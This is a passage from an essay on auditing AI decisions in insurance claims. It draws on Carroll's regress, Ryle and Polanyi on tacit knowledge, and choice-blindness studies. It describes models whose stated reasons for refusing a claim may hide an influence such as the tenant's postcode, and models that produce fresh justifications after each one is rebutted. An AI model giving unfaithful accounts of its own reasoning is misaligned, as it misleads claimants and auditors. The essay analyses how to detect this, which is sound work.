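A checker can still detect an omission that mattered by asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether mould can form within days. If the model answers yes, and adding that statement to the file changes its advice, the objection was already available to the model and the refusal depended on leaving it out. The checker can also run the model repeatedly on files that are identical except for the address. If U appears in 12 of 20 traces for one street and 3 of 20 for another, the address is affecting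 which objections the model raises.

Nobody yet knows how to trace such a choice to its source. Gurnee and colleagues showed that the question a model is asked affects which concepts enter the J-space, but they haven't identified the mechanism. Critical questions help because they require some considerations to be written down, but whoever writes the questions, rather than the model, then chooses those considerations.

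### Carroll's regress

The residue described so far depends on how today's models work. Lewis Carroll found a limit that applies to any reasoner. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", published in the journal *Mind* in 1895, Achilles offers the Tortoise an argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.
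- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, and challenges Achilles to make him accept it. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles needs D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. By the end of the story, Achilles has nearly filled his notebook, and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

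The usual lesson is that a rule of inference has a different role from a premise. Accepting the rule means drawing the conclusion when one accepts the premises. Adding the rule to the premises only makes a longer list from which someone still has to draw the conclusion.

S has the same structure. Even after an analyst supplies its missing warrant, someone or something still has to infer gradual damage from the mould and the warrant. If the analyst writes down that inference too, another remains. Structured argumentation avoids this regress by keeping rules separate from premises and having a solver apply the rules. But stating a rule in a language model's prompt doesn't ensure that the model will follow it, so a checker has to test whether it does.

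Carroll's story shows that the insurer can't write down the warrant behind every inference, though it can write down the warrant for any particular inference in the record if the tenant asks. A workable rule is to stop at steps that both sides are willing to take, and to reopen a step if either side later objects to it.

### Tacit knowledge

Gilbert Ryle used a related regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). If every intelligent act required a person to consult a rule first, then consulting that rule intelligently would require another rule, and nobody would ever act. He concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that certain statements are true. Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, he noted that people can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others but usually can't say how.

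A loss adjuster with thirty years' experience might press the plaster and say that a leak is old. She may be right more often than a colleague with a checklist. If the insurer accepts only judgments she can explain, it loses some of her skill. A model trained on a million photographs might have a similar skill.

Some philosophers reject Ryle's distinction. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in "Knowing How" (2001) that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. Even if they are right, the rider may be able to identify that way only by demonstrating it, which doesn't help anyone write it down.

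A more serious difficulty for an insurer is that tacit skill and prejudice look alike. When the adjuster feels that something about a claim is wrong, the feeling could come from thirty years of inspecting wet plaster or from the tenant's address, and she may not know which. The only way to tell is to compare her verdicts with what builders later find in the walls, separately for each area. The same check works for a model, and it doesn't require an explanation of how the adjuster or the model reaches a verdict.

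### Replies to the problem

One reply is that people are no better at explaining their own reasoning. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, wrote in 1929 that he waited for a hunch about the right outcome and then looked for the law to support it. In experiments on choice blindness, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly gave them the photograph of the other one. Many didn't notice and explained why they had preferred the face they had in fact rejected. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache cite this work in their part of the commentary and see a parallel with the addition case. They add that people can genuinely introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking.

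This reply is enough to show that a decision can stand even though its stated reasons came afterwards. An appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gives without asking what else influenced the judge. But the reply isn't enough for predicting or auditing decisions. One model may handle every claim an insurer receives, so a hidden preference can affect far more cases than any single judge could decide. The insurer can also test for such a preference by rerunning a claim with a different postcode, which nobody can do with a judge, so it has less excuse for not knowing.

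Another reply is that a justification is worth contesting whether or not it reports what moved the model. Suppose the insurer promises to refuse a claim only when it can defend the refusal. If the tenant then defeats S, she gets paid, and it makes no difference to her whether S or the postcode moved the model. That is enough to settle her claim, as long as the insurer has to state all its grounds at the outset. Otherwise the model can write a new justification each time she defeats the last one, with almost no effort from the insurer. The reply doesn't help someone who wants to repair the model.

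The insurer can also build a system that decides only on what it can state, such as an ArgLLM with a neutral root. A strong enough objection can then change the verdict. The neutral-root version was about eight percentage points less accurate than chain-of-thought in Freedman and colleagues' tests, although ArgRAG showed that arguing from documents can raise accuracy. Some of the reasoning also remains unstated, because a language model still chooses and scores the arguments.

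That gain seems worth a few points of accuracy when a model's decision could refuse someone a benefit or an insurance payment. It probably isn't worth it for identifying a dark patch as mould, where a tested record of correct identifications is more useful than a list of stated features. An insurer could also combine the two approaches by letting the model approve claims on an unexplained judgement but requiring stated grounds for every refusal. The added errors would then mostly be payments the insurer didn't owe, and the tenant would never have to argue against unstated grounds.
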